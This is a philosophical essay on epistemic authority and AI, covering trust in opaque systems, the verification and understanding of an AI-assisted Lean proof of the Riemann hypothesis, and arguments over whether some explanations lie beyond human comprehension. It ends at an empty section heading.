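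Whether newer systems undermine this argument depends on which abilities it refers to. If these are abilities such as solving problems that nobody has solved before, recent AI results in mathematics count against it, at least in that field. If they include caring about the truth or taking responsibility for one's beliefs, better performance will make no difference, but then it is unclear why a user should mind that a system lacks them. A patient wants her scan read correctly, and a network may do that better than a doctor even if it doesn't care about the truth.

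The idea of a hybrid fits a radiologist who knows when a network tends to fail and corrects it. Together they can do better than either alone. The idea is less helpful when the person cannot assess the output, since someone who accepts every answer from the AI in the example is right 95 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone.

### Does opacity defeat authority?

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares people who rely on opaque AI with laypeople who rely on specialists. A specialist's reasoning is a "black box" to almost everyone else. A patient would need something like her doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning completely. Yet people reasonably take medicines and evacuate before hurricanes on the word of experts they do not understand. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they can establish trustworthiness in another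 way, she argues, it may sometimes be ethical to use an opaque system even when a lot is at stake.

A radiologist and a neural network may be about equally opaque to a patient, but the radiologist is hardly opaque to another radiologist, because the two can look at the same scan and argue about a shadow on it. Nobody yet understands the network as well as radiologists understand each other, though interpretability researchers are trying to. The patient's trust in her doctor also depends partly on such colleagues, who trained and examined the doctor and might notice if the doctor's work became careless. So Ross's argument is strongest for laypeople, but their trust in doctors depends partly on specialists' understanding of one another, and specialists don't have that understanding of a network.

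The philosopher Eloïse Boisseau objects to this family of arguments in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026). According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Boisseau denies that being equally opaque makes human experts and AI systems fit for the same blind trust. In the announcement of a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau also criticised presenting such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses", as though they were knowers in their own right.

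Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the analogy was meant to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, both scientific instrument and expert. Duede draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same mixture of features. He argues that people justify believing that instruments are reliable in one way and that experts are reliable in another, and that neither way works for deep learning. For instance, a thermometer maker knows why mercury rises with heat, and a doctor can answer a colleague's questions, but a neural network's users may have neither that kind of knowledge nor that kind of answer.

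Majszak and Sartori's reply is right about what the analogy has to prove, since a source can have authority without being an expert. Jäger mentions a grandmother who can tell her grandchild how fish breathe without being much of an authority on fish to anyone else. But the step that Boisseau criticizes, from shared opacity to equal trust, is still weak. Opacity is no reason to trust either of two opaque sources. People need positive evidence for trust, and they have different evidence about doctors and networks.

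The most obvious evidence that a network is an epistemic authority is its record of tested results, but philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Baron thinks good inductive evidence can justify trust in an AI that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks opacity rules such trust out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, largely sides with Baron. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold 2 without needing to trust it. But Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using reliable but opaque AI can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

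These positions are more compatible than they seem. A doctor may be right to act on a network's prediction and still, like Matilda, be poorly equipped to defend it to a patient.

Opacity can make it hard to discover where a system stops being reliable, even though it doesn't reduce the system's accuracy. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time on some range of questions is right that often whether or not anyone knows how it works. But users may not know where that range ends. In the earlier example of the network that reacts to a smudge left by one hospital's scanner, a second hospital with a different scanner may read about the network's excellent record and never suspect that its own patients fall outside the domain. In the example with two kinds of questions, an explanation that revealed the boundary would have raised the users' accuracy from 86 to 90 per cent, but it would not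 have increased the AI's advantage over them on questions within its domain.

### Better, known to be better, and owed deference

Jäger distinguishes a de facto authority, who is in a much better epistemic position than you, from an authority you correctly recognise as one. Some philosophers require only that you believe someone is in a better position, which would make a charlatan an authority for anyone he fools. Jäger also thinks the gap between you and the authority has to be substantial. He would not normally call someone who is right 80 per cent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the better one is right in only 53 per cent of their disagreements, so neither has much reason to defer to the other.

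A system can be far better than people at a task before anyone has reason to think so. Suppose a network predicts earthquakes ten years ahead with perfect accuracy. On the day its makers switch it on, it is already better at this than every seismologist, but a seismologist who ignored it would be doing nothing wrong. She would need a record of successes, or some other evidence, before she could recognise it as an authority.

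People can also credit an AI with superior knowledge it doesn't have. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links a model's visible reasoning to people's impression that it knows better than they do. It argues that a technology is a legitimate authority when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do, as they do with calculators. That condition is much harder to meet, even for specialists, when a system can discuss almost anything.

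A person who recognises an authority's superiority may still not owe it deference. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that when someone tells us something, she invites us to trust her, and that to trust her we must lower our guard, which includes setting our own reasons aside. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees and that we can lower our guard without dropping it. Keren's argument is also hard to apply to a neural network, because testing a protein-structure predictor's answer by experiment does not wrong the predictor, whereas a friend may be hurt if you check what she told you.

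If anyone has a duty to rely on such a system, they seem to owe it to other people. A doctor who ignores a much better diagnosis because she dislikes computers may wrong her patient. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people might still have towards those who know better, once they reject preemption. One plausible answer for AI is a duty to take its output seriously, but not to believe all of it. How seriously would depend on the evidence for its reliability and on what is at stake for others.

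People may also have good reason to think for themselves even when a better answer is available. A medical student who always looks at the network's reading first will give more correct answers this year, but may learn less about reading scans. Her teacher might tell her to write down her own reading before she sees the network's. An experienced radiologist could do the same because, if she sees the network's answer first, she may agree with it whether it is right or wrong. Her agreement would then give the patient no more reason to trust the answer than the network's record already did.

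## Can a proof be fully checkable and still not be understood?

In medicine, it can take years to find out whether an AI system's answer was right. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes find out within a day by checking a proof line by line. Mathematics is therefore a good place to study what remains of the problem of authority once nobody doubts the answer. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November 2026.

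### What they proved

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) occur. Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and around a large number x about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For a trillion, the estimate is 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, a difference of 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of x, and at a trillion it could be at most about 1.1 million.

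Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which Euler had rewritten as a product with one factor for each prime. The sum has a finite value only when s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all these other points have real part 1/2. Each of them adds a ripple to the error in the estimate of the primes, and a point with real part b adds one that grows roughly like xᵇ. For every point with real part b there is another with real part 1 − b, so the ripples stay smallest if b is always 1/2.

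Computers had confirmed this for more than ten trillion of the points, but evidence of this kind has misled mathematicians before. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate of the number of primes up to x falls below the true count infinitely often, even though it is too high for every x that anyone has tried. The first reversal is probably near 10³¹⁶. Only a proof could rule out a similar counterexample to the hypothesis among the unchecked points.

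### The release and the checks

On 20 November Alpöge posted an archive of Lean code and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, gives the archive's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge had worked for months with Claude, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of a model that Anthropic had not released. Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of related functions and so covers primes of particular kinds, such as those that end in 7.

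Alpöge said he was publishing only code because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a "joke". The actual length was 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge added that he had not limited the length of the Lean version, since he could not produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

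Lean code can establish a theorem without a readable version because Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a statement only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from statements already accepted. Mathematicians often write "clearly" or "by standard arguments" and leave the reader to fill in the missing steps, but in Lean a person or a program has to supply them.

To verify the proof, people first had to compile the code, which means running all of it through Lean to see whether any step fails. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology managed this shortly before noon on release day, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported, and others soon followed. Compiling alone isn't enough to verify a proof, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the code still compiles, with a warning. Rubinstein therefore also listed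 every assumption the theorems depend on, and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean is software and may contain bugs, so the Lean and Mathlib communities next ran other checkers, which several people had written in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Two more, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The communities ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with them.

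A proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one intended. An author could redefine "real part" so that every number had real part 1/2, and then easily prove a sentence that looked exactly like the Riemann hypothesis. To guard against this, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. A program called the comparator and a second, independent program confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement as the one in that file.

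The only task left for people is to judge whether Mathlib's statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement, only a few lines long, is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.) Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement before anyone had a proof.

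On the day of the release, J. L. Nielsen objected that some of the proof's intermediate definitions were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines the objection by rebuilding the archive and tracing its dependencies. A trivial intermediate definition may be pointless, but it cannot make the conclusion false, because the kernel accepts each later step only if it follows from what came before, and a trivial fact makes nothing new provable. Only the definitions in the final statement affect which theorem the code proves, and the comparator had dealt with those.

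### The missing "why"

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, published the four questions behind these checks eight days before Alpöge's announcement. He had no complaint about the answers, but he told The Register that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, was more critical. He told Quanta Magazine that a proof in Lean bypasses understanding because it is valid as long as the symbols follow the rules, while the real aim of mathematics, like that of the rest of science, is to answer the question "why?". He thought this proof did not answer that question at all, and that Alpöge's note contained "nonsensical statements".

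A proof can establish that a mathematical statement is true without explaining why. A much easier theorem illustrates the kind of explanation Buzzard and Radziwiłł found missing. If you add up the odd numbers from 1, you always get a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. You can prove this by noting that the first odd number is 1² and that the difference between n² and the next square is always 2n + 1, the next odd number. This proof is complete, but you may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A square of dots shows the connection. To make it one dot wider and taller, you add an L-shaped border along two sides, and each border needs two more dots than the last. Someone who sees this can also work out what happens with cubes, where the first four layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots and add up to 64.

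Mathematicians do not yet have anything like the square of dots for the Riemann hypothesis. Like Lackey's oncologist Matilda, they know the answer but cannot explain why it is correct. More detail would not help them, because the code already contains every step.

### Do proofs owe people reasons?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that something has gone wrong with the idea of proof itself. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians routinely trust one another, but in principle each of them could check a proof alone. That requires grasping the ideas in it, which is why proofs have had to be intelligible and easy to share.

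Informal proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, so it is surprising that they establish anything. The standard explanation is that someone could always turn a good informal proof into a formal one, with every inference written out. This explanation has made formal proof look like an ideal that ordinary proofs only approach. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof and adopt an ideal that includes insight.

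The reply is that formal checking establishes truth, which is worth having even without insight. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". They can now drop that condition from all of them. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to give the right answer only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis held. Programmers can now rely on the test completely without understanding the proof.

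Intelligible writing doesn't guarantee truth either. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Brian Conrad had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

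About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, many more than a referee could expect to catch. McBurnett reports that they also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would itself prove the hypothesis. As of 30 November, then, nobody could explain the existing proof, and the explanation in the manuscript did not amount to a proof.

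De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean code leaves out something mathematicians want from proofs, but this does not make the proof an "empty triumph". Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true before 20 November, and the proof now lets anyone find out. Their argument is better as a case for what mathematicians should do next than as a reason to call the question open.

### Simon says

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised the same issue in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. For part of their proof, a computer checked well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which nobody could repeat by hand.

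Tymoczko thought that proofs had traditionally been convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through all of it and check it, and the four-colour proof was not. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted it had changed what they meant by a proof and now knew a theorem partly through an experiment with a machine. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likewise says that earlier technologies shifted standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences.

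Tymoczko illustrated the change by imagining mathematicians on Mars who work much as people do until a genius called Simon appears among them. Simon proves his first results in the usual way, but later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. Other Martians can prove only some of these results themselves, but they trust Simon so much that they accept the rest too, giving "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko asked how "by computer" differs from "Simon says".

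A machine-checked proof resembles Simon's word in some ways, because most mathematicians who now believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on a report that the proof passed the check. They have not gone through the proof themselves, and could not. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that libraries of formal proofs will grow faster than anyone can read them, and says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

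But the Martians have only Simon's record to rely on. Even if he has been right a thousand times, they cannot tell whether today's result is his first mistake. Alpöge's readers do not need to know how often Claude is right, or even whether it is honest, because any error would have shown up in the checks. Anyone who doubts a step can also read it in the file. If Alpöge had announced only that Claude was sure of the hypothesis, mathematicians would have been in the Martians' position.

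Mathematicians still need some trust, but they place it in the checkers, which they can better assess. A kernel is small enough for a programmer to read. If six checkers each had one chance in a thousand of wrongly accepting the proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all six would do so would be one in 10¹⁸. The true chance must be higher, because the checkers all apply the same rules and a mistake in those rules would affect every one of them. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron make such a mistake unlikely. Dozens of people also compiled the code on their own machines and got the same export file, which makes a hardware fault implausible.

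Tymoczko was still right that this knowledge is partly empirical, because it depends on how some machines behaved in November 2026. But the same is true when people check a proof, because a referee is also a physical system that can make mistakes. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability had never been part of what makes something a proof, and that people needed it only to check whether they had one. If Teller was right, Lean has made surveyability unnecessary for checking. People may still need it to understand the theorem, which was De Toffoli and Duede's point.

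### The system, the length and the idea

People may not understand a proof like this one because the system that found it is opaque, the proof is too long, or nobody has found an idea that connects its steps. Older cases show that these problems do not have to occur together.

| Proof | What found it | Length | Organising idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | People, with an ordinary program | Too long to check by hand | Well understood |
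| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | An ordinary search program | About a page | Not apparent at first |
| Riemann hypothesis, as released | A mathematician and an opaque network | Far too long to read | Known only in outline |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened | People and an opaque network, rewriting the original | Readable by a determined team | Known only in outline |

The idea behind the four-colour proof is fairly simple. Appel and Haken drew up a list of small arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them. They then showed that if a map containing one of these arrangements needed five colours, so would some smaller map. There is therefore no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five. A student can understand this in an afternoon without checking any of the arrangements, so even a very long proof can have a clear organising idea.

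The Robbins conjecture, a 1930s question about the laws of logic, is nearly the opposite case. William McCune's program EQP found a proof by searching through equations according to rules that McCune had written, so the program's workings were understandable. A patient reader can check the proof by hand, but it consists of long strings of symbols that do little to explain why the conjecture is true.

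For the Riemann hypothesis, length was the easiest obstacle to reduce. One person reading the original code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years. Within five days, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to produce the compact edition of about 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks at the same pace, although its lines are probably harder to read. They also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both editions prove the same theorems as the original. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) compares the versions and cites the compact edition's description of itself as "a rewriting" of Alpöge's proof. Most of the original's length evidently came from how Alpöge and Claude had produced it and had little to do with the hypothesis.

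Claude's opacity does not affect whether the proof is correct, but it may make the proof harder to understand, since people often learn a lot from hearing how someone arrived at an argument. If interpretability researchers could trace what Claude did, they might find an idea that guided its search, or only a huge number of small attempts, mostly failures, with no guiding idea that a mathematician would recognise.

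Alpöge's note and Rubinstein's guide to the new proof give some clues to the proof's organising idea. The note describes what Alpöge wanted to carry over from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a relative of the Riemann hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. To show that such an equation cannot have too many solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. Rubinstein's guide similarly derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over the powers of primes. This looks like the counterpart of Stepanov's limit on solutions, but the guide does not prove the inequality, which is the difficult part.

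The idea may also be hard to see because the proof draws on so many parts of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five machine-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof came out as the broadest. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined one field to another. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that software did the sorting, largely from the names of files and results. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had joined before. According to Zador, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can tell so far.

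Zador compares the proof to the play of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The comparison may be hasty, because a proof can draw on twelve fields and still have a central idea that explains why it needs them. Alpöge's reference to Stepanov suggests that he at least began with such an idea.

### Digesting the proof

Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Tao argues that mathematicians want more than just to find proofs. They also want to verify them, because many are wrong. But a verified proof may be unreadable, and even a readable one may not affect what other mathematicians think or do. Tao divides problem solving into five stages, and by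 early December the Riemann proof had gone quickly through only two of them.

| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Complete on 20 November |
| Verifying it | Complete on 21 November |
| Explaining it clearly | Several drafts, with gaps |
| Acceptance and use by other mathematicians | Belief that it is correct, and first attempts to extend it |
| A place in the standard theory | Not begun |

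In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization and considers the most valuable, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". This is also the slowest stage and the one where Tao expects AI to help least. The stages used to go together, because someone who solved a famous problem usually had to invent a technique, explain it to colleagues and train students in it. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress. Tao thinks AI may break this connection, and that mathematicians should therefore give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest results.

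Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Journals have good reasons to adopt this standard. But calling the Riemann proof "incomplete" could mislead, because the argument has no logical gap, even though mathematicians have not finished their work on it.

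Making the text easier to read would not be enough either. Tao recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers as a young man, which taught him how Bourgain thought. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. An AI-written account may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

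People began trying to explain the proof almost at once, mostly with the help of AI. Rubinstein's guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that specifies which steps it takes on trust. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* mentions a reading of the whole compact edition by AI agents, which no human had yet refereed. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

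Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the result depended on three published theorems that nobody had yet checked in the same way. Being able to extend an argument to new cases is a sign of understanding it. But AI systems probably did most of this work, and if so, the extension is not evidence that any person understands the method.

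The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the proof will take years. That may be too pessimistic, since Sernau and colleagues cut its length by a factor of more than 200 in five days. But a shorter proof is not always more enlightening. Twenty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, other mathematicians had reduced the list of arrangements to 633 and still needed a computer to check them.

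## Are there true explanations no human could understand?

Mathematicians may take years to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has given a good reason to think that they never will. Some philosophers believe, though, that there are truths about the world that no human could understand, however hard people tried and however good their teachers were.

An explanation can be beyond people in four ways, only one of which is as serious as that. It may take too long to go through, like the original code of the Riemann proof. Or it may require holding more in mind at once than anyone can. Suppose a disease depends on twelve genes, each with two versions, and the effect of each gene depends on all the others. A geneticist could read the full table of 4,096 combinations in a day or two. But people can keep only about seven separate items in short-term memory, so unless the table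 follows some simpler pattern, she could look up any patient's risk without ever seeing how the genes work together.

An explanation may also use concepts that nobody has yet. The idea of a genetic code would have baffled Charles Darwin in 1859, but a good teacher could have explained it to him. Finally, an explanation may use concepts that no human could learn from any teacher. Only this last obstacle would be a limit in principle. Summaries, diagrams, computers and lessons can help with the others, though not always enough.

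### The case for a limit

Colin McGinn called such a limit "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, and there could likewise be natural facts that humans cannot think about.

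McGinn also imagines a mind in which every idea must be a copy of something perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. So a mind can be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer.

McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but people can't find that property by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, or by looking at the brain, where they see only more tissue. He adds that a full theory would have to cover bats, and that anyone who understood how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding insects by echo would have to know what that experience is like, which humans apparently cannot. This last step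 is questionable, since a theory might explain when and why bats have such experiences without conveying what they are like.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against people who think that talk of inconceivable truths makes no sense. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis he opposed as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then someone with roughly our mental capacities could conceive that it exists. Nagel considered this a form of idealism because it makes what can exist depend on our minds. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he compared us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, and one of them argued that truths beyond their understanding were impossible, he would be wrong, because relativity would still be true. We may be in the same position compared with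 some cleverer being.

The New York Review of Books illustrated the point with a dog that cannot understand calculus. Nagel's own comparison, to nine-year-olds, is better because they can talk, count and ask why. It shows that there could be truths we can't understand, but not that there are any.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks we should expect some true explanations to be beyond human understanding. He distinguishes problems, which people could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not. Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that Chomsky reasons by analogy with language. Children learn their first language quickly because they are born ready for grammars of a certain kind, and this same readiness excludes other grammars. Chomsky supposes that people also have an innate capacity for forming scientific theories, which lets them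 grasp some theories but not others. He does not regret this limit, because he thinks a mind without such structure could not discover anything.

David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether the form of human mathematics limits what people can understand. Every proof is a finite sequence of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Ordinary language has the same form, and it developed for purposes such as talking round a campfire after a hunt. Wolpert argues that either we are very lucky and reality fits this form, or people cannot conceive of the parts that do not. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might also think it was lucky that scent trails were enough. Wolpert suspects that some idea may be as necessary for understanding reality as the idea of a question, and as far beyond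 us as questions are beyond a single-celled paramecium.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. All the other species we can assess lack the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, so we probably lack them too. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, if all n cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost 1 when n is in the billions. But no other species can read either, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans cannot read.

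The argument about symbols is more interesting, but finite strings can describe a great deal. Mathematicians prove theorems about infinite sets in a few lines. Wolpert replies that mathematicians can only refer to such sets and cannot grasp them directly. Yet they can use what they know about infinite sets and extend it to new cases, which is what understanding means here. Present AI systems also work entirely with finite strings of symbols. If these strings cannot capture some part of reality, AI has the same limit, and the argument gives no reason to expect AI to understand what people cannot.

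### Would advanced AI be incomprehensible?

Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that no human will be able to completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He gives several arguments for these claims, and they vary widely in strength.

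He begins with a mortgage model that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred with their weights would be useless to the applicant, and one that gave only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

This is sometimes true. Suppose that the bank refuses anyone who scores above 5, that an applicant's debt and missed payments add 6 points, and that all the other facts together could take off at most 0.8. The bank will then refuse her because of her debt and missed payments, whatever else her application contains, and an explanation that says so is short and completely accurate. If the other facts could take off 2 points, her debt and missed payments alone would not be enough to explain the decision. Yampolskiy's argument also treats leaving something out as a kind of inaccuracy. By that standard, an explanation of the tides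 would be inaccurate if it left out Jupiter's tiny pull on the sea.

Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. No method can shorten every file, because there are 2ᴺ strings of N noughts and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But most of these strings are random, while a network that does well on new cases has presumably found some regularity in its data. An explanation of a decision also doesn't have to let anyone rebuild the whole model. Nor is a shorter version always clearer, since a zip file is shorter than the text it encodes but a person can't read it.

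Yampolskiy next argues from differences in intelligence. Adults tell small children that babies come from a seed and an egg because the children could not follow an explanation of DNA, and he expects a larger gap between a superintelligent system and us. But those children usually learn about DNA later. He also predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another, so there would still be nobody with an IQ of 250 if everyone became twice as clever. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about one person in 10²³.

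The theory of computation shows that some machines are limited in principle. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot always tell whether the brackets in an expression match, because it can track only a limited depth of nesting, while a machine with unlimited paper can track any depth. Yampolskiy thinks people are like the weaker machine and a superintelligence is like the stronger one. But a real AI system has finite memory too, and people can also use paper. He concedes that people are in the same class as the machines "theoretically, given infinite time".

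Wolpert considers minds that would belong to a higher class because they could answer questions no ordinary computer can, such as whether any given program will ever stop. Nobody knows how to build such a mind, and today's AI runs on ordinary computers.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy reasons that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions must be inexplicable. But if a statement can't be proved from certain axioms, the AI can't prove it from them either. If the AI adds an axiom and then finds a proof, people can add the axiom too. At most, the argument suggests that some truths have no explanation, not that they have one people cannot understand.

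These arguments make it likely that complete accounts of large AI systems will often be too long, or involve too many interactions, for people to understand. Yampolskiy is also right that restricting an AI to decisions people can understand may sometimes lead to worse decisions. But none of this shows that an AI would use concepts that people could never acquire.

### Are people universal explainers?

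The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans could understand any true explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers. A computer above a fairly low threshold of complexity can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks humans have passed a similar threshold for explanations. He argues that if an alien or an AI understands something, its understanding must consist of some computation, which a human brain could also carry out with enough speed and memory. People can get more of both from tools. Deutsch thinks that supposing something would still be beyond them is no better than believing in the supernatural.

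When asked about consciousness in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, he answered that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The word "worth" allows for exceptions. He could say that the table of 4,096 gene combinations, if it follows no pattern, contains nothing worth understanding beyond its entries.

Deutsch's argument is convincing for explanations that are merely too long, and it often works for those that involve too many things at once, since people can write down what they cannot hold in their heads. It is less convincing for concepts, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. A clerk could likewise calculate a language model's next word by hand without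 knowing why that word came out. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, this would take roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications, or more than 6,000 years at one a second.

Some philosophers reply to Searle that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't understand it. Deutsch has a better reply, that people would learn the explanation rather than run it on paper, by changing their own ideas until they understood it. Perhaps they could, but the analogy with computers does not establish this. A computer can run any program because somebody can copy the program into its memory. People have to learn concepts because nobody can copy them into a human brain, and whether people could learn all of them is the point in dispute.

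The people in Nagel's comparison, who have a permanent mental age of nine, could follow simple written rules with pencil and paper, so they too could in principle carry out any computation. If Nagel is right, they would still never understand relativity. Deutsch would have to say they lack only speed and memory, and would eventually understand it with enough of both. That is a claim about what makes some people better at learning than others, and the theory of computation cannot settle it.

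### Minds with tools

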